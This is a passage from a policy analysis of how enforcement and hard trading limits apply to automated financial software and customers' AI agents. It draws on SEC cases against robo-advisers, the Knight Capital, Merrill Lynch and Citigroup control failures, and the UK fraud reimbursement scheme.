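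Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales. The SEC found in *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) that it did not. Its software could trigger a wash sale simply by rebalancing a portfolio. At least 31% of accounts had some wash sales, but these made up only about 2.3% of the losses harvested. Wealthfront, quoted in InvestmentNews' *SEC charges Wealthfront and second robo-adviser for false disclosures* (2018), replied that the average client's harvesting yield fell from 5.8% to 5.67%. If that yield is a share of the portfolio, a client with $100,000 had $130 less in losses to deduct, which would have saved about $39 in tax at a 30% rate. Most of that saving was only delayed, because a wash sale usually postpones the deduction.

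The SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018) concerned the firm's advertising, not its software's trades. Hedgeable advertised that its clients had earned 4.2% a year while those of two rivals had lost 0.53%. According to the SEC, Hedgeable left out 1,104 client accounts, more than 96% of the total, and kept those that had stayed invested for a full calendar year, which were likely to be the ones that had done well. It guessed at its rivals' returns from their websites. It also reported two-year returns as annual ones, so the 4.2% should have been 2.07%.

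Schwab advertised a robo-adviser with no advisory or hidden fees. The software kept between 6% and 29.4% of a client's assets in cash. Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept most of the interest. It told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the firm's own analyses showed that under most market conditions, holding the cash would earn clients less for the same risk. If cash paid 0.5% and bonds paid 3%, a client with $20,000 in cash would earn $500 a year less than if that money were in bonds.

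*In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (SEC, 2023) describes three separate problems at Betterment. The company's software went from scanning accounts for harvestable losses every day to scanning them every other day, while its marketing still promised daily checks. Betterment also harvested less for clients who combined certain portfolios, and did not tell them. Two coding errors switched harvesting off for about 760 accounts whose owners had switched it on.

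The SEC's loss estimates average about $76 per affected account for the less frequent checks, $310 for the portfolio restriction and $1,570 for the coding errors. The coding errors affected the fewest clients but cost each of them the most. Betterment found both coding errors only after someone outside the company asked about an account, and by then one had lasted almost three years.

| Firm | What it told clients | What the software did | Harm to clients | Sum paid | From start of conduct to order |
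|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront | It monitored all accounts for wash sales | Allowed some wash sales | About 2.3% of harvested losses | $250,000, to the US Treasury | 6 years 2 months |
| Hedgeable | Its clients had far outperformed rivals' clients | Not at issue | No figure | $80,000, to the US Treasury | 2 to 3 years |
| Schwab | There were no hidden fees | Held 6% to 29.4% in cash | Lower returns in most markets | $187 million, to clients | 7 years 3 months |
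| Betterment | It checked accounts daily | Checked every other day, and skipped some accounts | About $4 million in tax benefits | $9 million, into a fund for clients | 7 years 3 months |

### What the delay does to the threat

Much of the delay arose because the conduct went on for years before anyone stopped it. After it ended, the SEC still took about two and a half years to reach an order against Wealthfront, three and a half against Schwab and four against Betterment.

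A seven-year delay barely weakens the threat of punishment for Schwab, which will still exist and had to pay interest on its gains. The delay matters much more for a start-up. A company with a 20% chance of closing each year has about a 21% chance of surviving seven years, so a $10 million fine that far off has an expected cost of only about $2 million when the company decides how much testing to do. Hedgeable had already stopped managing money by the time the SEC fined it.

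A large, sudden loss should come to light faster than these did, because most clients would notice an empty account but not $76 in missing tax benefits. The investigation would still take time, and the money could be gone within minutes. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

### Two faulty models at professional managers

AXA Rosenberg, which managed money for institutions, is a better test of whether punishment reaches rare, large losses. Its investment model chose portfolios largely without human involvement. In April 2007, two programmers linked a new risk model to the program that picked the stocks. Some parts of the risk model sent percentages and others sent decimals, and the code didn't convert between them. A 5% figure might arrive as 0.05 instead of 5, much like the confusion between dollars and cents in AP2's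 specification. As a result, the program gave too little weight to risks that many stocks share, such as a fall in the whole oil industry.

The firm's simulations missed the error, and nobody independently checked the code. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) gives the sequence of events after that:

- **June 2009:** an employee found the error and proposed fixing it immediately. A senior official told staff to keep quiet and leave it alone.
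- **July and August 2009:** clients complained about poor performance, and the firm blamed market volatility.
- **September to November 2009:** the firm fixed the error without telling clients.
- **31 March 2010:** the firm told the SEC, on the day its examiners arrived.
- **15 April 2010:** the firm told clients, nearly ten months after the discovery.

The error reduced the value of 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios by a total of $216.8 million, an average of about $357,000 each. This was both a tail loss and a correlated failure, because one mistake in the code affected all 608. The firm repaid the clients in full and paid a further $25 million penalty. In September 2011, the SEC announced that Barr Rosenberg, who created the model, would pay $2.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from the securities industry for concealing the error.

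Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager, took much longer to act on a known weakness. According to the SEC's order of January 2025, employees had recognised by March 2019 that vulnerabilities in the firm's trading models could hurt clients' returns, but the firm did not deal with them until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money and paid a $90 million penalty.

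Two Sigma ignored the problem for more than four years even though the AXA Rosenberg case was well known by then. This is some evidence that penalties don't make firms careful enough, but it is limited because a firm that fixed a similar weakness out of fear of the SEC would never appear in an order.

### When it pays to hide an error

Penalties also affect what a firm does after it finds an error. Suppose the error has cost clients h, and the firm can either repay them now or say nothing. If it says nothing and the regulator finds out, it has to repay h and also pay a penalty F. With q as the chance of being caught, hiding the error is cheaper when

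q × (h + F) < h

which is the same as q < h/(h + F). The table applies this to three of the cases, using the sums each firm actually paid.

| Case | Clients' loss (h) | Total paid (h + F) | Hiding is cheaper if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg, including Barr Rosenberg's penalty | $216.8 million | $244.3 million | 89% |
| Two Sigma | $165 million | $255 million | 65% |
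| Betterment | $4 million | $9 million | 44% |

So a firm in AXA Rosenberg's position that cared only about money would have owned up only if it thought it was very likely to be caught. Real firms also worry about losing clients, and individuals worry about losing their careers, as Barr Rosenberg lost his. But the largest loss carried the smallest penalty relative to its size, the opposite of what deterring tail losses requires. The SEC may have had good reasons to be lenient, since it credited AXA Rosenberg's cooperation and prompt remedies.

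### Whether full disclosure would have made the conduct lawful

A registered investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to act in its clients' best interest. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides this into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty (FindKnowDo, 2019). The duty of care requires the adviser to give advice that is in the client's best interest, and the duty of loyalty requires it to eliminate its conflicts of interest or fully disclose them.

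In most of the robo-adviser cases, the firm could have carried on lawfully if it had told the truth. Wealthfront could have written that it tried to avoid wash sales but that rebalancing sometimes caused them. Betterment could have said that it would check accounts every other day. In Hedgeable's case, the only conduct to punish was the statement in its advertisement.

Schwab comes close to a direct test, because it kept holding clients' money in cash after the SEC's order. Charles Schwab now warns customers to understand the role of cash and how the company earns income from it, and the product is still legal with that warning. A private lawsuit did not stop the product either. ThinkAdvisor (2022) reports that six days before the SEC's order, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action in which investors argued that the product breached Schwab's fiduciary duty.

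Contracts can also shift losses to the customer. In July 2018, Betterment added a clause saying it was not liable for failing to harvest tax losses. The SEC objected that Betterment had not told existing clients about the change, but it did not object to the clause itself. Robinhood states in its published terms that customers bear the risk of their agents' trades, so the SEC would find it hard to make the same objection there.

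The conflict-of-interest cases follow the same pattern. In August 2021, the SEC (2021) charged SoFi Wealth with breaching its fiduciary duties when it moved about 20,000 client accounts into funds sponsored by its parent company. Under the duty of loyalty, a firm can often cure a conflict like this by disclosing it fully beforehand.

Disclosure would not have excused everything, because advisers must also have written procedures reasonably designed to prevent violations. Failing to have them is an offence even if the firm has said nothing false. The SEC found that AXA Rosenberg's research company broke this rule by not checking its code properly. Two Sigma's failure to deal with known vulnerabilities is a clearer example, because the weakness was in its controls, not its marketing.

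This rule comes closer to punishing dangerous authority, but it doesn't limit what the software may do. A firm could test its code thoroughly, document every change and still give the software permission to put a client's whole portfolio into one stock. The duty of care might prevent that for an adviser, since holding a single stock is rarely in a retired client's best interest. SEC examiners have criticised robo-advisers on this ground, but none of the six orders was based on how much authority the software had. The SEC told AXA Rosenberg and Schwab to hire consultants to review their procedures, but did not cap what either firm's software could trade.

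### What enforcement has achieved

Enforcement has a good record on repayment. Clients of AXA Rosenberg, Two Sigma and Schwab received or were due a total of about $569 million, and Betterment set aside another $9 million. The SEC described the AXA Rosenberg actions as the first over errors in a quantitative investment model and said they fully addressed the harm. Few of those clients could have traced their losses to a coding error on their own.

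The evidence that firms changed their practices is more mixed. Betterment went back to daily checks in 2019, brought engineers into its reviews of what it told clients, and in 2023 began to notify clients before changing their contracts. It also said it had invested heavily in compliance since 2019, according to Seward & Kissel (2023). Schwab said it had addressed the SEC's concerns years earlier, according to a statement in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*. Most of these changes came before the SEC's order against the firm that made them, so the investigations may have prompted them as much as the penalties did.

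There is less sign that the first cases scared other robo-advisers into compliance. In November 2021, almost three years after the Wealthfront and Hedgeable orders, SEC examiners reported on their visits to robo-advisers. BCLP's *The SEC Declares “You All Fail”* (2021) notes that almost every firm examined received a letter listing deficiencies. The problems included inadequate testing and advice that did not serve each client's best interest. Some may have been minor, and examiners may have picked firms they were already worried about, but fines of $250,000 and $80,000 had clearly not brought the industry into compliance. InvestmentNews' *SEC fines robo-adviser Emperor Investments for false disclosures* (2021) reports the third case of this kind, a $25,000 fine for misleading marketing, which seems unlikely to have helped much.

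Examinations may be more useful than fines for preventing rare, large losses. The prospect of an examination made AXA Rosenberg confess, and an examiner can find weak testing before it costs anyone money.

The robo-advisers in the cases above caused few large, sudden losses. Betterment's clients, for example, lost an average of about $160 per account. Defenders of enforcement can cite this record, but robo-advisers mostly bought diversified funds, which limit the damage from any one company's failure. If a fund holds equal amounts of 500 companies and one goes bankrupt, the investor loses 0.2%, whereas an agent that had put all of a client's money into that company would lose all of it.

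The software therefore had little opportunity to cause a disaster, so it is hard to credit punishment with the absence of one. Diversification worked much like a limit set in advance. The fiduciary duty may have been part of why firms chose diversified funds, and if so, the law deserves some credit. But that would support putting a duty on whoever runs an agent, not relying on fines alone.

### What carries over to an outside agent

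An outside agent may have no registered adviser behind it. The AXA Rosenberg order illustrates how much this matters, because the SEC charged an unregistered parent company and two registered advisers over the same error. The SEC charged the parent under a general law against misleading investors when offering or selling securities. That charge required only negligence, not intent. The SEC charged both advisers with breaching their fiduciary duty, and also charged the one that built the model with having inadequate procedures.

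An unregistered developer could also face charges for making false claims about a trading agent, at least if it made them in connection with offering or selling securities. But it would not have an adviser's duty to act in customers' best interest or to maintain written procedures, so the rules that punish weak controls mostly wouldn't apply to it.

The SEC or a court could change this by deciding that the developer is an investment adviser. A developer might argue that it sells the same general-purpose software to everyone and gives no one personal advice. FindKnowDo notes that the SEC's 2019 interpretation did not address how far the law covers "impersonal investment advice". The developer's argument seems weak when the agent chooses trades for one customer's account based on that customer's goals, but it is untested.

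Repayment would work for AI agents only if someone has the money. The developer in the earlier example, with $2 million in assets, could have repaid less than 1% of AXA Rosenberg's clients' losses. A large broker could pay, but it would deny fault. Securities law would also do little for a customer whose agent sends a bank transfer to the wrong person, because no one has sold the customer an investment.

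The low rate of disasters among robo-advisers is the part of their record that applies least to outside agents, because an outside agent need not hold diversified funds. If the agent's developer has been honest about the risk, there may be no false statement to punish and no duty to enforce.

### What would settle the question

A useful test would be a case in which an outside agent causes a large loss and its developer made no false statements. If the SEC could still obtain full repayment, for instance by treating the developer as an adviser, punishment would reach much further than the existing orders suggest. A settlement would be weaker evidence than a court ruling, since the developer might pay just to avoid a trial.

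A ruling would show whether the law applies, but not whether it makes agents safer. To test that, a broker could count the serious errors made by agents run by registered advisers and by outside agents that trade under the same limits. If the limits differed, they could explain any difference in errors, just as the funds that robo-advisers bought may explain their safety.

Such a study could take more than two years, even with 100,000 accounts in each group. Suppose serious errors occur in 1 in 10,000 outside agents a year and 1 in 20,000 of the advisers' agents. The first year would produce about ten errors against five, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap would reach twice its standard error after nearly two and a half years, with about 24 errors against 12. Customers who choose a registered adviser may also be more cautious to begin with, so the broker would have to compare customers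 with similar accounts and instructions.

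## Do hard limits hold when they are tested?

The stock market has a long record of how prospective limits work in practice. Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010) has required US brokers to use pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches an exchange.

The rule addressed a problem much like the one agents now pose. Only registered brokers can join an exchange, so everyone else trades through a broker's connection. By 2010, some brokers were letting customers with fast trading programs send orders straight to the exchange, under the broker's identifier but without passing through its systems. Traders called this "naked" access when nobody checked the orders on the way. The broker was legally responsible for these trades but might not even know about them, as the SEC (2010) pointed out when it adopted the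 rule. Some brokers simply took the customer's word that the customer had suitable checks.

The SEC illustrated the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

### What the rule requires of brokers

A broker must set a credit threshold for each customer, based on the customer's finances and trading patterns, and a capital threshold for its own trading. Its systems must reject any order that would exceed the threshold, and they must count orders when the customer sends them, before they trade. If a customer with a $10,000 threshold sent 50 orders of $1,000 in one second, a system that counted only completed trades might let all 50 through, while one that counted orders would stop after the tenth. The broker may count orders at less than their full value if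 its records show that many never become trades.

The broker must also block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of line or because they seem to duplicate earlier orders. In one of the SEC's examples, a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders come to $4,000, so only a price check would catch the error.

The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker can buy the software from another company, but not from the customer or the customer's affiliates, and only the broker's staff can adjust a threshold. The SEC reasoned that a customer who ran the checks would be "policing itself". The same reasoning applies to an agent that can change its own spending cap.

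Finally, the broker must review its checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls but does not say how high the thresholds should be, because a broker for small investors needs different limits from one that serves high-speed traders. This flexibility is sensible, but it lets a broker have every required check and still set the thresholds badly.

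### Knight Capital's disconnected limit

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the disaster of 1 August 2012 to Power Peg, an old function in the router.

A counter stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

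In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight began installing the code on its eight servers in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of them and nobody checked the work.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", and sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

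When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' original ones. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that those orders were complete, but it did not send that information to the router.

Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem without disconnecting from the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

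In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

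Several checks could have prevented the loss or kept it small:

| Check | When it could have worked | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting Power Peg after moving the counter | 2005 | Knight learns that Power Peg no longer stops |
| A second technician reviewing the installation | 27 to 31 July 2012 | Knight finds the missed server |
| Staff reading the error emails | From 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened | Knight fixes the server or switches it off |
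| Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it | Soon after 9:30 a.m. | Knight blocks the excess orders |
| Linking position limits to the router | Soon after 9:30 a.m. | Knight blocks further orders, whatever the cause |

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. Even if a connected limit had taken a full minute to work, the loss would have been roughly $10 million.

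Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen. Senior staff noticed the position growing when the market opened, but the screen did not show the limits, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it already had them for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

Knight had no hard limits that could stop these orders, so the case is poor evidence against such limits. It is much stronger evidence that a legal requirement does not ensure that firms install them. The market access rule had applied to Knight for more than a year. Its compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed the annual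 certificate in March 2012, believing that Knight complied.

Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Knight had a strong incentive to be careful, since the $460 million loss fell on the firm itself. But it seems to have underestimated the risk, which is one of the cases where Shavell expects liability to fail.

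The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, more than 14 months after the loss. A law that requires limits in advance can still depend on later punishment to make firms comply.

### Merrill Lynch's limits were too high

Merrill Lynch had the checks that Knight lacked. Its systems could block orders because of their size, value or price, or because they looked like duplicates, and traders could not override these checks. But the thresholds were so high that mistaken orders rarely reached them.

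The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Merrill's limit for it was 5 million shares per order, or about 63 days' trading. Merrill set some other limits as high as 25 million shares, and cut these to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating.

From late 2012 to mid-2014, Merrill's mistaken orders disrupted the market at least 15 times. In April 2013, it used the wrong trading program for a customer's order to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys, and the price fell more than 99% in under two seconds. According to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, most orders from Merrill's institutional share-trading business had faced limits of 5 million to 25 million shares, so an order of this size would have passed. A limit of 50,000 shares would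 have blocked it.

Merrill reviewed its controls regularly, but in those reviews it never considered whether the thresholds were low enough to be useful. It found that the controls worked as expected, which was true in the narrow sense that they would have blocked an order for 26 million shares.

Merrill paid the SEC $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the rule. Its parent company, Bank of America, said it knew of no client who had suffered harm, because the exchanges had cancelled most of the mistaken trades (InvestmentNews' *SEC fines Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for lapses causing mini-flash crashes*). Cancelling share trades can limit the harm from mistakes, but payments are much harder to reverse, so payment limits need to be more reliable than trading limits.

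### Citigroup's controls stopped most of a mistaken order

UK rules on algorithmic trading resemble the market access rule. Firms must have suitable trading limits, prevent mistaken orders, and fully test and monitor their systems. MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities markets, has similar rules. The EU's technical standard also requires firms to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once.

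An error at Citigroup's London business tested the UK rules on 2 May 2022, when a trader tried to sell $58 million of European shares. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value in dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. The error at AXA Rosenberg was also a confusion over units.

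The trader did check the total. But a data feed was down, and the software used −1 as the price of each unit, so the screen showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a $58 million sale.

| Stage | Amount stopped | Amount remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the order | none | $444 billion |
| Hard limits block the largest single-stock orders | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
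| Automatic checks suspend orders after selling begins | $163 billion | about $25 billion |
| The trader cancels the order after about 14 minutes | the rest | $1.4 billion already sold |

Automatic checks stopped about 94% of the mistaken order. But $1.4 billion was still sold, 24 times what the trader had intended, and Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell by about 4% within five minutes.

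It also helped that the trading program was designed to spread its sales over the day, so most of the remaining $25 billion had not reached the market when the trader noticed the mistake. A program built to sell immediately could have done far more damage in the same 14 minutes.

Warnings were much less effective than hard limits. The trader saw a pop-up with 711 messages, only 18 of them visible without scrolling, and dismissed every warning the software let traders override. One warning was that the whole order exceeded $100 million, but it did not give the order's value because of the missing data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the correct total of about $196 billion.

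The hard limits had gaps because they applied only to individual stocks, at $2 billion each. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the size of whole orders since 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the entire order in London. Citigroup added one there 11 days later. But even this limit would let through a $580 million order from a trader who meant to sell $58 million and typed an extra zero.

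Citigroup had also weakened a check that suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. It raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the mistake. The 5% setting would have reduced the amount sold.

The human monitors did not help. The usual team had handed its duties to another desk because of staff leave, and that desk did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

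The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls. The regulator's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a June 2018 internal audit of the business that later made the mistake. Of the 19 controls the auditors tested, only three were automatic. Years of supervision had not led Citigroup to extend to this business a limit it already used in New York, which weakens the earlier suggestion that examinations do more than fines to prevent large losses.

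In May 2018, Citigroup staff worked around a limit on order size. A European exchange had rejected their order to buy about 3.5 million shares because it was worth more than €20 million, so they split it into two smaller orders and resubmitted them. The first went through with no limit on the price, but the second missed the closing auction, and staff overlooked the rejection of a matching order to sell. The one-sided purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. An agent trying to complete its task could easily split an order in the same way, so a limit on each order needs to be paired with a limit on the combined value of related orders.

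The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority's part of the case was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to a note published by 11KBW (2024) and written by Thomas Ogg, a barrister who advised the regulator.

### The successes that nobody counts

These cases became public because controls failed. If a broker's checks block 10,000 mistakes and let one through, the public may hear only about the one. Citigroup's case is unusual in that regulators published how much the controls stopped, but they did so only because the controls did not stop everything. If New York's limit had applied in London, the trader would probably have corrected the order, and few people outside the bank would have heard about it.

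Researchers have studied the market access rule's effect on trading, which is easier to measure than the mistakes it prevented. When the rule was new, the head of one automated trading firm argued that it would create a two-tier market in which brokers traded fast and their customers traded slowly (Markets Media's *Market access rule debated*). Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021) found in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* that the checks slowed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. But this also gave the firms that quote prices more time to react to news, which made trading cheaper for everyone who traded at those prices. This is good evidence that the rule harmed trading less than critics feared, but it doesn't show how many errors the checks caught.

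Brokers' records of rejected orders could help to fill this gap, but a blocked order is not necessarily a mistake, because the customer may have wanted a very large trade. One rough test is whether the customer sends the order again. If a broker blocks 1,000 orders in a year, and customers get approval for 900 of them and resend them unchanged, the checks probably stopped about 100 mistakes at most. This test would not work for agents, which might resend a mistaken order automatically.

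Limits do have weaknesses. Knight did not connect its limit to the router, Merrill set its limits too high, and Citigroup had no limit on the whole order. Each weakness existed long before the loss, and an inspector who asked how large a mistaken order could get would have had a good chance of finding it. An agent's next mistake, by contrast, may be one that nobody has thought to test for. This difference is a decent argument for relying on limits, provided that someone checks the numbers.

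### What already applies to a customer's agent

The market access rule covers orders from ordinary customers and makes no exception for orders that software generates. A broker that sends an agent's order to an exchange is responsible for that order, even if the broker states in its terms that it does not monitor the agent. Robinhood's disclaimer may affect whether it owes the customer money, but no contract with a customer can remove a duty that the SEC imposes on brokers.

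However, the rule's stated purpose is to limit the broker's own exposure and protect the market. Suppose an agent spends all of a customer's $60,000 on one company's shares, and the shares fall by 90%. The customer loses $54,000. Because the customer paid in full, the broker loses nothing and had no reason to set a credit threshold that would block the purchase. If the agent had borrowed to buy the shares, the broker would have been at risk too. The rule's credit thresholds therefore do much more to stop customers from losing money they do not have than to protect their savings.

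The check for mistaken orders is more promising, but brokers may not set it with small customers in mind. In the earlier example, an agent that misunderstood an instruction bought $100 of a stock every minute and spent $39,000 in a day. The SEC wants brokers to consider a customer's trading history when they decide what counts as a duplicate. A broker that did this carefully could stop the agent after a few purchases. But a check built to catch a program sending 1,000 orders a second would miss one small order a minute.

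The firm that sends an order to the exchange also may not know whose order it is. Knight received its 212 orders from other brokers, which had customers of their own. Under the rule, a firm in Knight's position can treat each of those brokers as its customer and set one threshold for all of that broker's trading. A $500 million threshold for a broker with a million customers doesn't protect any one of them. The rule lets the firm hand some legal compliance checks to the broker that knows the customer, but not the financial thresholds.

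The rule also applies only to securities. It would not stop an agent from sending a bank transfer to the wrong company, and would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde from giving away its tokens.

MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading seems to fit many agents, because it covers trading in which a computer decides things like whether, when or how much to trade, with little or no human involvement. It is less clear whether a broker becomes an algorithmic trader when a customer's agent makes those decisions. The definition may not apply at Scalable Capital, where customers approve each trade.

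US regulators have not yet written separate rules for customers' agents. Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC for its view, citing concerns about brokers' responsibilities (Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*). FINRA has concentrated on the agents that brokers use. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that clear limits on those agents' authority are becoming a basic expectation, though the rules have not formally changed. Extending that expectation to customers' agents would be a natural next step.

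### What a rule for customers would require

A market access rule for customers would have to limit how much the customer could lose, not only how much they could owe the broker. For an agent that buys shares without borrowing, the simplest version is a cap on the total of its orders over a rolling 24 hours. Coinbase already offers this for crypto, so it is practical.

The cap would have to be related to the customer's normal trading. If a customer with $60,000 usually trades $500 a day, a cap as loose as Merrill's, at 63 days' worth of trading, would be about $31,500, more than half the account. That would satisfy a rule that only required a cap, but it would not be much use to the customer.

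A hard limit would also have to cover everything the agent can do. Citigroup's limits on single stocks did not limit the whole order, and a cap at one broker does not limit what the agent does at another. The SEC described a simple solution for brokers that connect a customer to several exchanges. If the customer's total threshold is $1 million and there are five exchanges, the broker can allow $200,000 at each, which works even if the exchanges never share information. A customer with a $1,000 budget and two wallets could likewise cap each at $500, but the agent could not then use money left over in one wallet to make a larger purchase from the other.

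An order above the cap should fail, and the agent should not be able to override the cap or split the order to get around it. If the system cannot work out what an order is worth, it should reject the order. When Citigroup's data feed failed, its software instead displayed a made-up price and let the trader continue.

The broker would also need a plan for when something goes wrong. Knight's engineers spent 45 minutes looking for the fault while the router kept trading. A broker should first disconnect an agent that appears faulty and cancel its unfilled orders, then look for the cause. This could inconvenience a customer whose agent was working properly, but a customer can usually manage without an agent for an hour.

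The annual review should include an estimate of how much an agent could have lost under the current settings. Merrill's reviews confirmed that its limits worked but didn't include this estimate, and Citigroup tested its systems one at a time without following an order through all of them. A broker could set up a test account and have an agent send an order 100 times too large, then the same small order hundreds of times, to see which orders get through. If brokers also had to report how many orders from agents they blocked, and how many of those customers then approved, regulators could begin to count the mistakes that limits prevent.

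## Does making firms repay reduce losses or move them?

The UK is the best place to test whether firms prevent more losses when they have to pay for them. Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that no other country makes firms refund victims of authorised push payment fraud.

The results since the scheme began in October 2024 seem to contradict each other. Frontier Economics, which evaluated the scheme for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that losses over Faster Payments were about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. But the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, puts total losses at £576.4 million for 2025, up 19% on 2024.

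### Why one count fell and the other rose

Most of the difference arises because Frontier Economics counted each scam when it happened, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. Suppose someone sent £20,000 to a fake investment fund in March 2024 and discovered the fraud in June 2025, and the bank closed the claim later that year. UK Finance would count that loss in 2025, although the payment came before the scheme began.

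Investment scams may take up to 18 months on average to report, and they account for £63 million of the £92 million rise in 2025. The table uses UK Finance's figures.

| Year | Cases | Losses (£m) | Losses without investment scams (£m) | Losses sent abroad (£m) | Share returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 154,614 | 420.7 | 311.3 | 22.7 | 42% |
| 2021 | 195,996 | 583.2 | 411.5 | 28.3 | 44% |
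| 2022 | 207,372 | 485.2 | 371.1 | 24.7 | 59% |
| 2023 | 232,427 | 459.7 | 351.9 | 25.9 | 62% |
| 2024 | 231,474 | 484.0 | 325.9 | 49.9 | 56% |
| 2025 | 248,070 | 576.4 | 354.9 | 69.6 | 61% |

Excluding investment scams, losses in 2025 were almost the same as in 2023. UK Finance's figures also include payments that the scheme doesn't cover, such as transfers abroad and payments by larger companies. So the fall that Frontier Economics found is probably real for ordinary domestic scams, but total losses have not fallen. Nobody can yet tell whether the scheme has reduced investment scams, because victims are still discovering the ones that began after October 2024.

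### How much victims get back

In the scheme's first 18 months, firms repaid 88% of the money lost in reimbursable scams, or £316 million, according to the PSR (2026). The 88% excludes claims that firms judged to be outside the scheme. Customers made about 438,300 claims, and firms accepted about 301,500 of them as reimbursable.

Frontier Economics found that firms now repay 65% of all confirmed losses over Faster Payments, up from 54%. This figure is more relevant to a victim who doesn't yet know whether the scheme covers their payment. UK Finance's broader figures show no improvement on 2023.

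Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35. Large claims took longer. In the first year, firms closed 78% of claims within five days, but these made up only 60% of the money.

Firms refused 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, but Frontier Economics found that one firm refused 28% of its claims by value for this reason, while most large firms refused almost none. Five firms rejected about 20% of claims by value as ordinary disputes with a seller, and others rejected 2% or less. Some of this variation comes from how firms record claims, but victims of the same scam can still get different answers from different banks.

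The scheme therefore reduced some losses and moved others from customers to firms. Frontier Economics estimates that customers are £73 million a year better off. Of this, £34 million is money they would have lost for good in scams that no longer happen, and £39 million is extra refunds. Firms' total refunds haven't changed, because they now repay a larger share of a smaller loss. But firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, so the net gain to society is £17 million to £29 million.

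### What caused the fall

The repayment scheme started for every firm on the same day, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The best evidence that it worked is that losses fell most at the firms with the most to lose from it. Before October 2024, firms that received stolen money rarely had to refund victims. Afterwards, the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%.

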